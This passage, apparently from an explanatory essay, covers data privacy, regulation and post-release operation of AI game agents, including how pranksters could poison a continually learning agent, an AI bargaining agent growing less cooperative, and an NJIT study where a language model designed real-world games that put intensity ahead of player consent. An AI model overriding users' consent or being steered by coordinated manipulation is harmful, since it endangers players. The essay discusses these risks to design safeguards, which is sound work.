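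The study shows that a company with named recordings could often recognise the same player under a new account in the same game. It doesn't show that someone can follow a player from one game to another, because all the movements came from Beat Saber, where everyone repeats similar swings. The player being identified was also always among the candidates. BeatLeader's users chose to share their recordings, and its privacy policy allowed data analysis, but a player who publishes a recording to prove a score may not have thought about being recognised by it.

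A studio can reduce the risk by processing movement data on the headset and deleting the recordings once it has trained the agent. But the studio then can't use the recordings to retrain the agent or to find out why the agent misread someone's gesture.

Pokémon Go led to a similar dispute over scans of places. In November 2024 Niantic, which then ran the game, announced that it was building a "large geospatial model", an AI model of physical locations, partly from scans that players had made with their phones. After critical news coverage, Niantic added a note to its announcement saying that scanning was optional, that players had to visit a public location to do it, and that just walking around while playing did not train an AI model.

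So the game did not secretly film everyone who played it, though the players who did scan might not have agreed to every later use. PCGamesN's reviewer mentions, without giving evidence, a claim that Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones. The reviewer was suspicious of Ella partly because of this claim and partly because Krafton had invested in a defence company, so doubts about one company's use of data can make players distrust another company's agent. An augmented reality character that scans people's living rooms would need clearer limits than a game that scans statues.

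Where China's measures apply, Article 16 requires providers to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' interactions. A conversation with a companion character can easily contain such information. The law firm Han Kun describes the duty more broadly than the article does, as covering interaction data used for training, and warns that companies may have to change schemes that use people's data unless they opt out.

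### Running the agent after release

A frozen agent stays the same as the version people tested, so once players find a weakness, they can exploit it until the next update. An agent that keeps learning can correct its weaknesses, but players also influence what it learns.

Suppose the corridor agent keeps updating and takes whichever side most of its partners have taken. Ordinary players keep left 80% of the time, and a group of pranksters always keeps right. If the pranksters account for a share f of all meetings, they change the agent's side when

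$$0.8\,(1-f)<0.5,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad f>37.5\%$$

If each prankster plays ten times as often as an ordinary player, only about 6% of players need to join in. The studio could count each player equally, but it would then have to link every recording to an account and so keep more personal data.

Learning can also make an agent less cooperative unintentionally. In the disclosure experiment, S++ lowered its earnings target as people betrayed it, and lowered it further when they knew they were playing with a bot. A lower target makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. This affected only the current partner, but if a studio pooled what its agent learned from different players, new players would face an agent that already had a low target.

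Retraining at intervals is usually the better choice. The studio collects games, trains a new version, tests it with people and keeps the old one in case the new one fails. The drawbacks are that exploits last for weeks and each round of testing costs money. If players want an agent that remembers them, the studio can freeze the network and store a separate profile for each player, so one person's pranks affect only that person's games. The Chinese measures require covered services to let users copy and delete their chat records. Deleting a profile is easy, but removing what a network has learned from someone's recordings may require retraining it.

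Speech filters delay replies and, as with Ella, make conversation duller. They will also miss some of what they should block, so players need a way to report what a character said. The Chinese measures require a convenient complaints channel with a deadline for responding. A complaint is hard to check without a record of the conversation, but recording every conversation is intrusive. The game could keep the last two minutes of conversation on the player's device and send them to the studio only if the player files a report. The studio would then have no record of remarks reported more than two minutes after they were made, and it would still have to pay people to deal with false reports.

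Protecting children also requires data. California's extra duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors. The Chinese measures require providers to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can block particular characters and limit spending. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use the service. The Chinese approach protects more children, but a studio may have to check everyone's age to find out who is a child.

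Players must be able to stop the agent at once, especially when the game takes place in real surroundings. NJIT's *Researchers Find Ethical Risks Where Mixed-Reality Gaming Meets AI* describes seven tests in which a language model designed games for real situations, such as being stranded in a city car park. Its designs sometimes put intensity ahead of the player's consent, particularly when the researchers told it "this is not a game". The researchers concluded that such games need human oversight and fail-safes. The tests covered only what the model wrote, so they don't show how often players would be harmed. Under Article 19 of the Chinese measures, a provider must stop promptly when the user asks to leave, and the character may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

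The studio needs its own way to withdraw the agent. If the model runs in a data centre, the studio can switch it off for everyone. If it runs on players' computers, as PUBG Ally does, the game has to check online whether the agent is still approved, so players can't use the agent offline. A scripted character should be ready to take over during a match, so that withdrawing a bad teammate doesn't leave the player without one. The studio then has to maintain and test both characters for as long as the game is on sale.
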